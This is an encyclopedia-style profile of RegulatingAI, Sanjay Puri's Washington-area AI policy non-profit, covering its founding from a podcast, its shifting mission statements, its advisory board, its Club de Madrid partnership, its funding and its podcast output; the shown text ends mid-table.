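# RegulatingAI: Sanjay Puri's AI policy organization, its founding and its stated mission

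## How Sanjay Puri came to found RegulatingAI

RegulatingAI is a non-profit organization in the Washington area that brings lawmakers, regulators, companies and civil society groups together to discuss rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Its founder and president, Sanjay Puri, is a technology investor who spent about two decades organizing Indian Americans in US politics before he took up AI policy. The organization grew out of a podcast Puri began in 2023. By the end of March 2024, it had a government affairs manager and was briefing congressional aides on Capitol Hill. Nearly all public information about its beginnings comes from Puri or RegulatingAI.

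### Puri's earlier work

Puri came to policy through the United States India Political Action Committee (USINPAC). A political action committee raises money to help elect or defeat candidates, and USINPAC works to advance the interests of Indian Americans. Puri founded it, according to *Sanjay Puri*, a speaker biography on the events site of The American Bazaar, an Indian American news outlet. On his own website, Puri gives his time as chairman as 21 years.

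His businesses are more closely tied to technology. AutoNebula, which he founded and chairs, invests in startups in connected transport (vehicles that exchange data with networks and with each other) and favors companies that link the United States and India. He also co-founded ACEL360, an accelerator that helps small and mid-sized federal contractors grow. On the podcast's web page, *Regulating AI*, Puri mentions work on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease with AI and companies that combined technology and healthcare, but he gives no dates and doesn't say what he did.

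Sanjay Puri's long tenure as chair of the political committee probably made it easy for him to find members of Congress to interview about AI. Someone who has held that role for so long knows many legislators and their staff, and his *Media Kit* says he has also testified in Congress as an expert witness on US-India relations.

AutoNebula gives Puri a financial stake in AI regulation. In an interview with The American Bazaar, apparently from 2024, he said the firm had worked with around 25 companies. He argued that differing rules across states and countries, not the technology, hold back autonomous vehicles. He founded a group that wants consistent AI rules, and he also invests in companies that would benefit from them. Those investments are relevant when reading his statements on regulation, but they don't make his argument wrong, and many people with no money in transport make it too.

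### The podcast

Puri called the show "Regulating AI: Innovate Responsibly". Apple's podcast directory lists his *RegulatingAI Podcast* (2023) as active from 2023 to 2026. The day and month of the first episode could not be found.

He built the show around one question, "How do we regulate AI without stifling innovation?", though the front page of his website says "killing" instead of "stifling". The question presupposes that there should be some regulation and that its main risk is to innovation. Someone who worried mainly about harm from AI might have asked how to innovate without hurting people. Puri wanted a wider range of guests than the question suggests. Alongside industry leaders and government officials, he wanted advocacy groups, small businesses, community colleges, labor unions and civil liberties advocates, whom he described as "not previously at the table".

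In the interview with The American Bazaar, Puri said he founded RegulatingAI because people were talking a great deal about innovation and machine learning but not much about policy and governance. He wanted to hear from people other than the chief executives of large companies, who have a vested interest, and he feared that a few firms would come to dominate AI as a few had come to dominate social media. He compared the safeguards he had in mind to the clinical trials that the Food and Drug Administration requires before approving a cancer drug and the checks that the Federal Aviation Administration makes on aircraft.

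The first part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the events of 2023, when governments discussed AI policy all year. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a series of forums on it in September, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November. Puri mentioned Schumer's forums in the same interview. His point about who was doing the talking is better supported, since the heads of the largest technology companies dominated the guest list at the first forum.

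One guest was Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois. According to the episode notes, Regulating AI's *Navigating the Challenges of AI Legislation*, the conversation began with whether AI needs regulation and whether Congress should set up an agency for it, then turned to the fear of falling behind China. Next came a model for legislation called PAST, which stands for privacy, accountability, security and transparency. The two then discussed regulatory capture, which happens when companies bend the rules meant for them to their own advantage, and whether developers should release large language models openly. Later they covered deepfakes in elections and the congressional timetable. By the time stamps, the first five of these subjects took about six minutes, which is enough time to introduce the arguments to a newcomer but not to test them.

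### From podcast to non-profit

The non-profit existed by the spring of 2024. The American Bazaar's *RegulatingAI, founded by Indian American Sanjay Puri, hosts congressional briefing* called it "newly established" in reporting on an event that March. Puri has described it as a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charitable and educational organizations. Such organizations may not support or oppose candidates, and they may lobby only to a limited extent. USINPAC, as a political action committee, exists to take part in elections. The new organization therefore meant a change of method as well as subject for Puri, who told The American Bazaar that RegulatingAI educates lawmakers and does not lobby them.

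In its entry for the Shorty Awards, a prize for social media and digital work, RegulatingAI said that requests for congressional briefings came "as a result of our Podcasts". The order of events is consistent with that claim, but RegulatingAI wrote the entry to win a prize, some time after August 2024, and did not name any congressional office that had requested a briefing.

The exact date Puri incorporated the organization is unknown because no incorporation record has come to light. The latest possible date is March 30, 2024, because RegulatingAI had called itself a 501(c)(3) in an online press release by then. There is no firm earliest date, but the description "newly established" and the start of the podcast together suggest 2023 or the first three months of 2024.

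The tax label doesn't reliably narrow the date further, because new organizations often use it while they wait for the Internal Revenue Service to answer their application. A US non-profit normally incorporates before it applies, and the answer takes anywhere from a few weeks to many months. If RegulatingAI had its answer by the end of March, Puri probably filed the incorporation papers in 2023 or very early in 2024. However, the tax authority can backdate its recognition to the day an organization was formed. Some of the paperwork may also be under the name of Knowledge Networks, another organization that Puri founded, because EIN Presswire's November release *Knowledge Networks Highlights Ethical AI and Inclusive Governance* (2025) presents RegulatingAI as a Knowledge Networks initiative.

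### The briefing on Capitol Hill

The new organization came into the news with a briefing for congressional staff on March 29, 2024. Speakers from the United States, the European Union, India and Africa sat on two panels. They discussed how countries other than the US regulate AI, the ethical questions AI raises, what transparency and privacy require, and how far governments should align their rules. Puri spoke on the first panel. Michael Taylor, RegulatingAI's government affairs manager, moderated the second and said that technologies like AI pose "a particularly unique and difficult challenge" for governments.

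RegulatingAI says the audience consisted of chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants from congressional offices, and senior professional staff from key committees. Briefing aides makes sense because members of Congress deal with dozens of subjects at once and rely on their staff to read the bills. Puri has said that it is unrealistic to expect every lawmaker to become an AI expert. Outside groups hold such briefings on Capitol Hill all the time, so the event gave RegulatingAI no official standing.

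Puri used his panel to argue that countries should harmonize their AI rules. He said that AI "knows no boundaries" and that countries could learn good practice from each other. In the later interview, he added that companies facing different rules in every market will innovate less, so the world needs a common framework. The European Parliament had approved the EU's AI Act, a broad law that sorts AI systems by risk and restricts them accordingly, on March 13. By Puri's count, Congress had seen more than 100 AI bills and passed none.

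Puri's published remarks from the briefing don't show whether he wanted countries to harmonize on strict rules or loose ones. Harmonization is also in tension with a concern he raised in the interview, where he warned that systems trained mostly on English and Western data could erode regional languages and customs. He pointed to countries that are building their own language models to protect their heritage. The two positions are compatible if a common framework covers, for example, safety and liability and leaves language and culture to each country, but Puri did not propose such a division.

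Three outlets covered the briefing, but their accounts all come from RegulatingAI, which organized it. The American Bazaar acknowledges that it drew on a press release, and it added little reporting of its own. Nimish (2024) posted what appears to be the release itself, *RegulatingAI hosts a Congressional Staff Briefing on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on the Indian trade site Electronics Era on March 30. Security on Screen, a security trade site, ran most of the same text under the same headline, with British spelling and without the ending.

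The accounts differ on one point. In the version Nimish posted, staff came from "all the Congressional offices", while The American Bazaar wrote "various". The second must be right, because aides from the offices of all 535 voting members of Congress would have filled a theater. Neither version gives a headcount or names a speaker other than Puri and Taylor.

The date of the briefing is also slightly uncertain. Only The American Bazaar gives one, March 29, 2024, which was Good Friday. Congress was in recess, so it would have been an unusual day to gather chiefs of staff. RegulatingAI may have sent out the release that day and held the briefing some days earlier.

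### Where the information comes from

Like the coverage of the briefing, much of the available material on RegulatingAI consists of paid press releases, which an organization writes and pays a service to distribute, and which news sites carry without doing any reporting. The November 2025 release, for example, appeared in the press release section of the website of Fox21, a television station. Club de Madrid, an association of democratic former presidents and prime ministers that works with RegulatingAI, keeps a copy on its own site. A reader could easily mistake it for news in either place. A headline from the following June, EIN Presswire's *RegualtingAI’s Sanjay Puri and Club de Madrid Lead Global Call* (2026), misspells the organization's name, and a site called International World Times repeated the error, which suggests that nobody there had read it closely. Releases like these are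 decent evidence that an event took place, and roughly when, but poor evidence of its importance.

A partner's page can confirm that the partnership exists, because the partner published it under its own name. If the page only reposts RegulatingAI's text, it doesn't independently support the other claims in that text.

Statements by the organization and by Sanjay Puri about themselves are the best source for what they intend, but weak evidence of what they have achieved. In his media kit, Puri takes credit for more than $300 million in trade between the US and India and for winning billion-dollar government contracts. The American Bazaar opened its interview with him with the same claims in nearly the same words, so their appearance there does not corroborate them. The podcast's Shorty Awards entry lists AP News, NBC, CBS, FOX and ABC among the outlets that have featured it but identifies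 no article or broadcast. A paid release on a local station's website would be enough to put a network's name on such a list.

Puri wrote the descriptions in the podcast listings, including the one that calls him an "AI regulation expert". The dates and episode count are hard to fake because they are generated when episodes are published.

Official filings would be the strongest evidence, especially Form 990, the annual return on which many US tax-exempt organizations report their income, spending and officers. An officer signs it under penalty of perjury. No Form 990 for RegulatingAI has come to light. That may mean little, since a non-profit that normally takes in $50,000 a year or less can instead file a short electronic notice with no financial figures, and an initiative of Knowledge Networks might appear only in that organization's return.

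## What RegulatingAI says it is for

Without a Form 990, which would include an official mission statement, the best guides to RegulatingAI's mission are the short self-description at the end of most of its press releases, a conference profile and an award entry. In nearly all of them, RegulatingAI presents itself as a group that brings people together and teaches them about AI rules. It has been less consistent about whom it serves and whether it also campaigns.

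### How the descriptions changed

In spring 2024, The American Bazaar reported that RegulatingAI's mission was to "bring diverse voices together to formulate AI regulation" and to provide a "Global AI Expert Network" for policymakers. Formulating regulation is ambitious because it means working out what the rules should contain. By June, RegulatingAI's *Global Leaders Join Regulating AI’s New Advisory Board* (2024) described the aim as shaping legislation and regulation "through education and dialogue".

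For that year's Ai4, an industry conference, RegulatingAI described itself as a platform for "grassroots advocacy" and a bridge between experts, companies, NGOs, academics, students and enthusiasts. Its other descriptions of itself don't list advocacy as one of its activities.

In a September 2024 release, RegulatingAI said it was working for "the democratization of AI control". Seven weeks later, in its release on Donald Trump's re-election, it described "a mission to democratize AI governance" instead. Taken literally, these are different aims, because control of AI depends on who owns and runs the systems, while governance depends on who makes the rules. RegulatingAI did not explain the new wording, which looks more like loose drafting than a change of plan.

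In a January 2025 release, RegulatingAI said it gives regulators, industry leaders and advocacy groups "the knowledge and tools necessary" to shape AI's future, and it repeated the sentence in a release that September. The January release also calls RegulatingAI an initiative of Knowledge Networks. RegulatingAI now says, in *Regulating AI and Club de Madrid Co-Host Global Webinar* (2026), that it "convenes policymakers, technologists, and civil society leaders" to advance "responsible and democratic AI governance".

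Between 2024 and 2026, RegulatingAI continued to talk about bringing sectors together and to use words like "ethical" and "responsible", but it never said how strict the rules should be. It stopped mentioning students and enthusiasts, and its focus moved from informing policymakers to governance worldwide. In 2024, democratizing AI governance seems to have meant letting more people take part. By 2026, "democratic" referred to elections, rights and democratic institutions, probably because of the partnership with Club de Madrid, which works on those subjects.

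The fullest statement of purpose is in the Shorty Awards entry, where RegulatingAI listed seven goals:

- bring together people from policymaking, civil society, academia and industry
- compare how countries and sectors regulate AI, looking for good practice and room for alignment
- explain technical and ethical questions to a broad audience
- draw attention to the views of underrepresented groups
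- encourage governments and companies to work together on responsible AI
- explore AI's effects on society, so that policy can balance innovation against risk
- give emerging figures in AI ethics and governance a platform

RegulatingAI entered its podcast for the award, so it makes sense that an interview show could meet most of these goals just by continuing. These goals are a weaker guide to the organization as a whole. In the same entry, RegulatingAI hoped for governance "centered on human values" but didn't say which values should take priority when they conflict.

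### Convening, educating, advocating and shaping policy

The self-descriptions run together four jobs that need different resources and leave different evidence.

Convening is the easiest to check because the organizer can publish who came and where they differed. Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* (2026), for example, announced a public report about six weeks after the group and its partners gathered 180 people in Geneva. RegulatingAI usually provides part of this information by naming its main speakers. It named seven speakers and two special guests for its webinar with Club de Madrid on May 12, 2026. But a second release about what appears to be the same session, carried by EIN Presswire, gives two other names for the guest from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency.

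Education needs accurate material and an audience that doesn't already know it. Attendance doesn't show that anyone learned. RegulatingAI could have asked congressional aides a few questions before and after its 2024 briefing, or counted the offices that later came back for advice. Anyone can check its podcast episodes for accuracy, but download figures don't show whether a legislator understood a bill better after listening.

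"Grassroots advocacy" probably meant raising awareness. Advocates want a particular outcome from a decision somebody has to make, and they usually write letters, testify or comment on draft rules. Grassroots advocacy also needs many ordinary people willing to press officials, but RegulatingAI's releases announce panels, partners and advisers, not petitions or letter-writing campaigns. US tax law also treats urging the public to contact legislators about a specific bill as lobbying, which Puri says RegulatingAI does not do.

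Any of the other activities might shape policy. To show that it has done so, RegulatingAI would need to point to a provision that changed, or to an official who credits it with the change. After a panel at a Financial Times summit in London, Puri said "we are advancing regulatory frameworks", according to RegulatingAI's November 2024 release, but he did not name one. The June 2024 mission, to shape legislation through education and dialogue, depends on an aide learning something and passing it on, and a member of Congress then changing a bill. That does happen, but a well-attended event is evidence only of the first step.

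### Its views on regulation

Puri has been calling for countries to align their rules since the 2024 briefing. In January 2026 he moderated a panel at Davos. Knowledge Networks' *AI in a Regulated World* (2026) reports that speakers on the panel complained of "accountability arbitrage" as companies deal with requirements that differ between countries. They wanted harmonized principles plus specific safeguards for each sector.

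At the 2026 session with Club de Madrid, the former Nigerian education minister Obiageli Ezekwesili suggested what should be left to global rules and what to national ones, which Puri had not done in 2024. All countries would accept a minimum set of principles and decide the rest for themselves. RegulatingAI then listed a "Minimum Global Baseline", anchored in human rights, transparency and non-discrimination, among its priorities. Most governments would accept those principles, but it is harder to settle what they would require of a company, and RegulatingAI has not said.

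The other long-running theme is giving developing countries a voice. When Jorge Quiroga, a former president of Bolivia, joined the advisory board in 2024, he asked for regulation that considers "the characteristics of developing nations". Mehdi Jomaa, a former prime minister of Tunisia, later promised to be "a strong voice for Africa and the Global South", according to The American Bazaar.

At the 2026 session, the ITU official said that a handful of countries hold the advanced systems while many others lack computing infrastructure, data and skilled people, so governance has to cover access as well as regulation. Ezekwesili warned that without investment in education and infrastructure, Africa might only consume technology developed elsewhere. Esko Aho, a former prime minister of Finland, was more hopeful about countries that use AI well in healthcare, education and public services. A government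 that cannot afford both would have to choose between building its own AI industry and adopting systems built by others, and RegulatingAI has not stated which it prefers.

Puri also argues that regulation and innovation are compatible. "Clear rules don't slow innovation—they scale it", he said at Davos. Closing the 2026 session, he described a growing consensus that societies must choose between "governed innovation and ungoverned risk". By contrast, he built his podcast around the worry that regulation could stifle innovation.

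Puri has a point, because a hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic system if nobody knows who is liable for its mistakes. But he compares regulation at its best with no regulation at its worst. He leaves out expensive rules that protect nobody, and products that do no harm without special rules. Most arguments about AI policy are over which rules to have, and both a company hoping for one light federal standard and a campaigner who wants every large model licensed could use his phrase.

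The Davos panelists, executives from a digital health company and a talent analytics company, were more specific. They wanted independent validation, traceable decisions and a way to appeal to a human before any large-scale deployment in high-stakes uses such as hiring and healthcare. The release summed this up as "no audit, no deployment". That would be a fairly demanding policy, but RegulatingAI has not clearly adopted it.

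### Bills, frontier models and catastrophic risk

Searches turned up no RegulatingAI position on any particular bill, including SB 1047, the California bill on the largest AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a narrower law that he signed in 2025. Other groups do take positions on bills. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publicly thanked Newsom for signing SB 53 (Kleinman, 2025, *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*).

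In January 2025, RegulatingAI commended Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. Puri called it "a pivotal moment for U.S. leadership in AI technology" and wanted startups to get access to the computing power. In November 2024, the day after the US election, the organization had congratulated Trump and described his plans to reduce AI regulation favorably, while asking for a "balanced framework" that protects the public.

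Its response to Trump's December 2025 executive order is harder to classify. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and allowed the government to withhold broadband funds from states whose rules conflict with federal aims. RegulatingAI's release, EIN Presswire's *President Trump Establishes National AI Policy Framework to Prevent Fragmented State Regulations* (2025), gives the administration's reasons at length and none of the objections, but it neither endorses the order nor quotes Puri.

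Other organizations responded more plainly to the White House's executive order on AI. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro (2025) called federal action "both prudent and justified" in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts", according to MacKenzie in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*.

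RegulatingAI had good reason to comment, because the order raised the same question about consistent rules within the United States that Puri keeps raising between countries. Someone who wants such rules might welcome the order, but it targeted state safeguards before Congress had passed anything to replace them. Less than three months earlier, RegulatingAI's *World Leaders Call for Urgent Action on Democratic AI Governance at UNGA80* (2025) had reported a call for "rights-first and risk-based" governance from the organization's roundtable with Club de Madrid.

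I also found no organizational position on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or on catastrophic risk. Puri did host a half-hour podcast interview with Otto Barten, founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to reduce the risk of human extinction. The episode notes, RegulatingAI's *Existential Risk in AI with Otto Barten*, list several ways AI could cause such a disaster, the danger of openly releasing artificial general intelligence, and a "pause button" for AI development. Hosting this conversation doesn't commit RegulatingAI to supporting a pause. The closest it has come to taking a position is a 2026 proposal for a dialogue on military AI, including autonomous weapons and cybersecurity.

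### Compared with two other organizations

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research non-profit incorporated in Washington, wants a society that is "more fair, more just, and more accountable", a mission at least as broad as RegulatingAI's. But its goals are much more specific. It supports the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI by name, and it monitors how countries carry out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also trains future policy leaders and assesses national AI policies in a report it updates every year, so critics can dispute the grade it gives a particular country.

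Partnership on AI is closer to RegulatingAI in method. Its *Public Policy* describes the organization as "not a trade group or advocacy organization" and offers to convene experts, build frameworks by consensus and help put them into practice. Its policy steering committee includes people from Microsoft, Apple and IBM alongside civil liberties and human rights groups. In 2026 it published a review of how well 13 organizations document the effects of their foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which many AI products depend. Although it says it is not an advocacy group, it also judges laws. *Statement from CEO Rebecca Finlay on the European Union’s AI Act* calls the act "a historic and necessary first step".

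RegulatingAI resembles Partnership on AI in wanting to involve every sector, and it shares the Center's language about democratic values. It differs from them in its reliance on former heads of government and, increasingly, in its place in a group of services for executives. In April 2026, Knowledge Networks launched PolicyOra.ai, which tracks AI regulation for users including compliance teams, researchers and senior executives. Puri promoted it by calling AI policy "a boardroom priority". RegulatingAI now includes PolicyOra in its "ecosystem of initiatives", although helping companies follow AI rules is a different purpose from helping legislatures write them.

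### Whether a broad mission helps

There is a reasonable case for staying broad. An organization that campaigned against the December order would have found it harder to get the administration's officials to attend its events, and one that applauded it would have put off state legislators. A convener with few fixed positions can invite both. Smaller countries may benefit too, since they rarely have the staff to follow AI policy in Washington and Brussels, and an informal webinar requires little of them.

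That benefit is limited because smaller countries already had an official way to take part in international talks on AI governance. Representatives from more than 170 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), an account by the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. RegulatingAI can still help smaller countries prepare and meet people, but the former presidents and prime ministers at its events no longer speak for their governments.

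The main objection to RegulatingAI's mission is that it is so broad that the organization could almost never fail at it. After the September 2025 roundtable, RegulatingAI and Club de Madrid committed to "supporting new UN mechanisms" and "building capacity in the Global South". They set no budget, deadline or number of people to train, so a single seminar could count as success. Neutrality would justify having so few commitments, but RegulatingAI has not stayed neutral, since it has praised Stargate and spoken kindly of Trump's deregulation. Partnership on AI's example suggests that a convener can publish work others can test, and even take a view on a law, while still bringing opponents together.

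## Who leads, advises and partners with RegulatingAI

Sanjay Puri runs RegulatingAI and speaks for it in almost every announcement. Its advisory board includes former politicians and a few outside experts. Its closest partner is Club de Madrid, which brings former presidents and prime ministers to RegulatingAI's events. RegulatingAI also has a close but poorly explained tie to Knowledge Networks, Puri's other organization.

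### Puri and the people around him

Puri's title varies between announcements. In June 2024 RegulatingAI called him its founder. By that November he was its "Founder and President", and he was still president in the autumn of 2025. In a release of June 8, 2026, RegulatingAI called him both "Founder and Chairman" and "Founder and CEO". Ten days later he was president again in a release on EIN Presswire.

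In a US non-profit, the chair normally leads the board, while the president or chief executive runs the organization and answers to the board. One person can do both jobs, but many non-profits separate them so that somebody can overrule the chief executive. The most likely explanation for the June 2026 titles is careless drafting, because both refer to RegulatingAI and Knowledge Networks together. Knowledge Networks called Puri its founder and CEO in 2025, but its founder and chairman in April 2026. For RegulatingAI itself, "president" is the most consistent title.

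Few other people appear in the announcements. Michael Taylor was government affairs manager in March 2024, when he moderated a panel at the congressional briefing. His name doesn't appear in the later releases about advisers and events, so it isn't clear whether he still works there.

At the Financial Times summit in London that November, RegulatingAI introduced two specialists as its experts. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, was its "Policy Expert" and joined Puri's panel on AI regulation. Ambica Rajagopal, the chief data and AI officer of the tire maker Michelin, was a "RegulatingAI Expert" and spoke about acquiring data, including how to handle privacy rules and data stuck in separate departments. Both had senior jobs elsewhere, so they were probably occasional advisers, not staff. They may have belonged to the "Global AI Expert Network" that RegulatingAI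 was offering policymakers that year, but the organization did not say so.

### The advisory board

RegulatingAI announced its eight-member advisory board on June 26, 2024. Mehdi Jomaa joined later. The American Bazaar's page of RegulatingAI stories lists his appointment above an item about an August 2025 conference, so he probably joined that summer or later.

| Member | Former office |
|---|---|
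| Cory Gardner | US senator from Colorado, 2015–2021 (Republican) |
| Steve Israel | US representative from New York, 2001–2017 (Democrat) |
| Jim Moran | US representative from Virginia, 1991–2015 (Democrat) |
| Steve Stivers | US representative from Ohio, 2011–2021 (Republican) |
| Daniel Donovan | US representative from New York, 2015–2019 (Republican) |
| Jorge Quiroga | President of Bolivia, 2001–2002 |
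| Esko Aho | Prime minister of Finland, 1991–1995 |
| Suresh Prabhu | Minister of railways, then of commerce, in India, 2014–2019 |
| Mehdi Jomaa | Prime minister of Tunisia, 2014–2015 |

All nine held high public office, and five sat in Congress. Former members of Congress are useful to an organization that wants lawmakers to listen, because they know how a bill gets through committee and which aides to call. Having both parties on the board also makes RegulatingAI harder to dismiss as partisan. Puri's years with USINPAC, his Indian American political committee, probably helped him recruit the Americans and Prabhu.

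However, all five Americans had left Congress by 2021, before ChatGPT came out and members began introducing AI bills in large numbers. They can explain how Congress works, but they have not had to vote on the kind of AI legislation RegulatingAI discusses.

In its Shorty Awards entry, RegulatingAI described the board as a group of AI ethicists, policymakers and technologists. Only "policymakers" clearly fits the nine members. None is known mainly for work on AI ethics. Jomaa trained as an engineer and Aho later worked as a Nokia executive, but RegulatingAI presents them as former prime ministers. The description would be more accurate if it also covered outside experts such as Rajagopal, whom RegulatingAI did not announce as a board member. The American Bazaar describes the board as senior figures from "government, policy, and industry", which is closer but still overstates industry's role.

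The board is also narrower than the range of people Puri wanted on his podcast, since RegulatingAI recruited none of the nine members to represent groups such as labor unions or small businesses. All nine are men. The board is more diverse geographically, with three members from developing countries: Bolivia, India and Tunisia.

RegulatingAI announced the members' old offices but not their current jobs, which readers need to know to judge the advice. Stivers, for example, left the House in 2021 to run the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses. A business lobbyist can properly advise a group that wants to hear from every sector, but RegulatingAI should have mentioned his job because his current employer has a more direct interest in regulation than his old constituents do.

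### The board's work plan

RegulatingAI gave the board four main lines of work:

- develop a comprehensive framework for AI governance
- promote international cooperation
- advocate for diverse voices
- explore what AI means for particular sectors

It isn't clear how these fit together. RegulatingAI listed them side by side, but Digital Watch's *Experts join Regulating AI's new advisory board*, a short summary of the announcement, treats the last three as parts of the framework. That would make sense, because a comprehensive framework would have to cover both international rules and the differences between, for example, hospitals and banks.

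The framework is also the easiest of the four to check, since it should produce a document. It seems to have been unfinished two years later, in June 2026, when RegulatingAI was still proposing to develop a minimum global baseline for AI governance, along with pilot projects in healthcare, elections, public services and education. Those proposals came from a webinar with Club de Madrid, and RegulatingAI did not credit the board with any of them.

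Two members described different expectations for RegulatingAI when they joined. Quiroga said it could be "the convening platform" for regulation that takes developing countries into account. Gardner wanted to help shape policies that would protect consumer privacy, prevent algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness in a system's results) and uphold democratic values. A few events a year would satisfy Quiroga's hope, but shaping policy as Gardner wanted would require drafting, and probably specialists whom the board doesn't have.

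The announcement left out how often the board would meet, how long members would serve and whether RegulatingAI would pay them, so it is hard to tell whether the board is active or only a list of supporters. Aho and Jomaa both spoke at the 2026 webinar, but RegulatingAI introduced them as members of Club de Madrid and didn't mention that they had joined its own board, perhaps because the Club was the more impressive credential for that audience.

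An advisory board can make recommendations but has no legal control over the organization. The directors of a non-profit corporation, by contrast, approve its budget, supervise its chief executive and have a legal duty to act in its interests. RegulatingAI's announcements do not name any directors, so they don't show who, if anyone, could overrule Puri.

### The partnership with Club de Madrid

Club de Madrid, which has more than 100 members from over 70 countries, began its partnership with RegulatingAI in August 2024. On its own page about the agreement, Club de Madrid commits to helping its members join RegulatingAI's advisory board and to collaborating on important events that RegulatingAI organizes.

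RegulatingAI's commitments are vaguer. The agreement implies that it will provide the board seats and organize the events, and Puri said it would bring "cutting-edge AI expertise". But the page doesn't specify the number of events, and it contains no promise of research or mention of money. Both organizations also commit to inclusive development, peace and sustainable growth through effective AI governance, goals that few people would oppose and neither organization could achieve alone.

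The first commitment had already been partly met, since Aho, a Club member, joined the advisory board about two months before the partnership. Jomaa is a better example of what the agreement was supposed to produce, because he is also a member and joined afterward. But The American Bazaar does not mention the Club in its report on his appointment, so it may not have resulted from the agreement.

RegulatingAI probably gains more from the partnership than the Club does. It was a young organization that had produced a podcast and one congressional briefing, and the Club gave it access to people whom governments and UN agencies recognize. For a roundtable in New York in September 2025, RegulatingAI could announce Danilo Türk, a former president of Slovenia and the president of Club de Madrid, alongside former leaders of Finland, Sweden and the Dominican Republic. It would have been much harder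 for Puri to assemble that group by himself.

The Club gets a partner that concentrates on AI, has contacts in Washington and is willing to organize and publicize events. María Elena Agüero, its secretary general, said the Club had already been working on digital change and democratic government since 2011. She saw the partnership as a chance to use the members' experience to shape AI governance. The Club also says the agreement should increase the "visibility and impact" of both organizations.

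The partnership can deliver visibility more easily than impact. Neither organization can make policy, although Puri said the partners were ready to "create impactful policies" for AI around the world. Former leaders do have real advantages, since they can call ministers, write to UN officials and say things in public that a serving prime minister could not.

### Other partners

RegulatingAI uses words like "partner" and "collaborate" for relationships of very different depth. It co-hosted a side event at a UN summit in Qatar in November 2025 with the Kenyan government, Club de Madrid and the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, according to a release on EIN Presswire. That shows cooperation on one event but doesn't establish a lasting agreement with Kenya or Stimson. RegulatingAI also said it had "collaborated" with the Financial Times summit, but the only contributions it described were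 appearances by its people in two sessions.

The link with the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, seems more durable. In July 2025, Knowledge Networks announced a partnership with AI for Good, the ITU's program of events on using AI for social benefit. Puri was master of ceremonies on the last day of that year's conference, according to The American Bazaar's *Knowledge Networks teams up with AI for Good to advance dialogue* (2025). He also recorded a podcast episode there with Frederic Werner, the ITU's head of strategic engagement. In 2026, an ITU official spoke at his webinar with Club de Madrid.

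Werner said that the ITU valued "partners like Knowledge Networks" and praised "their RegulatingAI series". The endorsement is useful because it comes from a named official at a UN agency. But he praised Knowledge Networks for bringing people together to talk, and did not say that its work had influenced an ITU standard or policy.

### Knowledge Networks

Werner's wording also shows that RegulatingAI's position had changed. The 2024 announcements of the advisory board, the London summit and the Club de Madrid partnership presented RegulatingAI as a non-profit in its own right and did not mention Knowledge Networks. From January 2025, it called itself a Knowledge Networks initiative. The 2024 releases gave a RegulatingAI email address, but the press contact for the New York roundtable in September 2025 was Upasana Das of Knowledge Networks, so the two organizations probably share at least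 some staff.

Knowledge Networks has listed RegulatingAI alongside the ERAI Fellowship, CAIO Connect (CAIO is short for chief AI officer), the AI Speakers Bureau, the Universal AI Awards, Moonshots.TV and PolicyOra, its service for following AI policy. In June 2026, RegulatingAI listed most of these in its own "ecosystem", along with RALC, apparently a certification in responsible AI leadership.

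The two lists give different impressions of which organization is in charge. Knowledge Networks lists RegulatingAI as one project among several, while in RegulatingAI's own list it seems to be at the center of the other projects. Club de Madrid named Regulating AI Inc. as its partner in 2024, yet Knowledge Networks was listed first at the event in Qatar. Since Puri founded both organizations, the distinction may not matter much in daily work, but a partner or donor would want to know which one had signed the agreement and would receive the money.

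### Legal form and funding

The name "Regulating AI Inc." suggests a corporation, and Puri has described RegulatingAI as a 501(c)(3) charity. An "initiative" is often a program that isn't a separate legal entity. Both descriptions could be correct if Knowledge Networks controls a separate corporation called Regulating AI Inc., or if the corporation still exists but Knowledge Networks now does most of the work. Searches turned up no Form 990 for either organization and no list of funders.

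In November 2024, RegulatingAI gave its address as an office suite in Reston, Virginia. A different organization, the Alliance for US-India Business, uses the same suite, according to the Internal Revenue Service data in *Alliance for US-India Business*. The agency classes the alliance as a business league, a non-profit that promotes the common interests of an industry or group of businesses. Donors cannot deduct their contributions to it.

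According to filing data on Civic Intelligence, Puri signed the alliance's return in November 2020 as its unpaid president. The alliance is also behind the US-India trade that Puri takes credit for in his media kit. RegulatingAI is a separate organization with a different purpose, so its finances can't be inferred from the alliance's. But the shared address suggests that Puri has run several organizations from one office, which would have made a new non-profit cheaper to start.

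## What RegulatingAI has produced and how far it reaches

RegulatingAI's main product is still its podcast. By mid-May 2026, Puri had released 171 episodes, about 100 hours of audio. RegulatingAI has also run panels and roundtables with well-known former leaders, and it published a newsletter for a while. It has no known policy papers or research reports of its own, and no known bill, hearing record or UN document cites it.

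### The podcast and its guests

Puri released 77 episodes in 2025, more than in 2023 and 2024 combined, but he slowed down partway through the year. PlayPodcasts, a podcast directory, lists 24 episodes from July 10 to December 31, so he must have released the other 53 before July 10. In the first months of 2026 he averaged slightly more than one a week.

The median episode lasts 35 minutes, but the ones Puri records at conferences are much shorter. Six interviews from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 lasted 14 to 20 minutes each, and one with Mastercard's chief data officer at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas lasted eight.

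RegulatingAI says the podcast brings together policymakers, civil society, academia and industry. That claim can be checked against the 39 episodes from September 2025 to mid-May 2026. The interview with the former newspaper editor Raju Narisetti seems to have been released twice under slightly different titles, which leaves 38 conversations. The table groups them by the guest's job at the time, or by former office for guests known mainly for that.

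| Guests | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Serving legislators | 6 |
| Other serving officials and diplomats | 7 |
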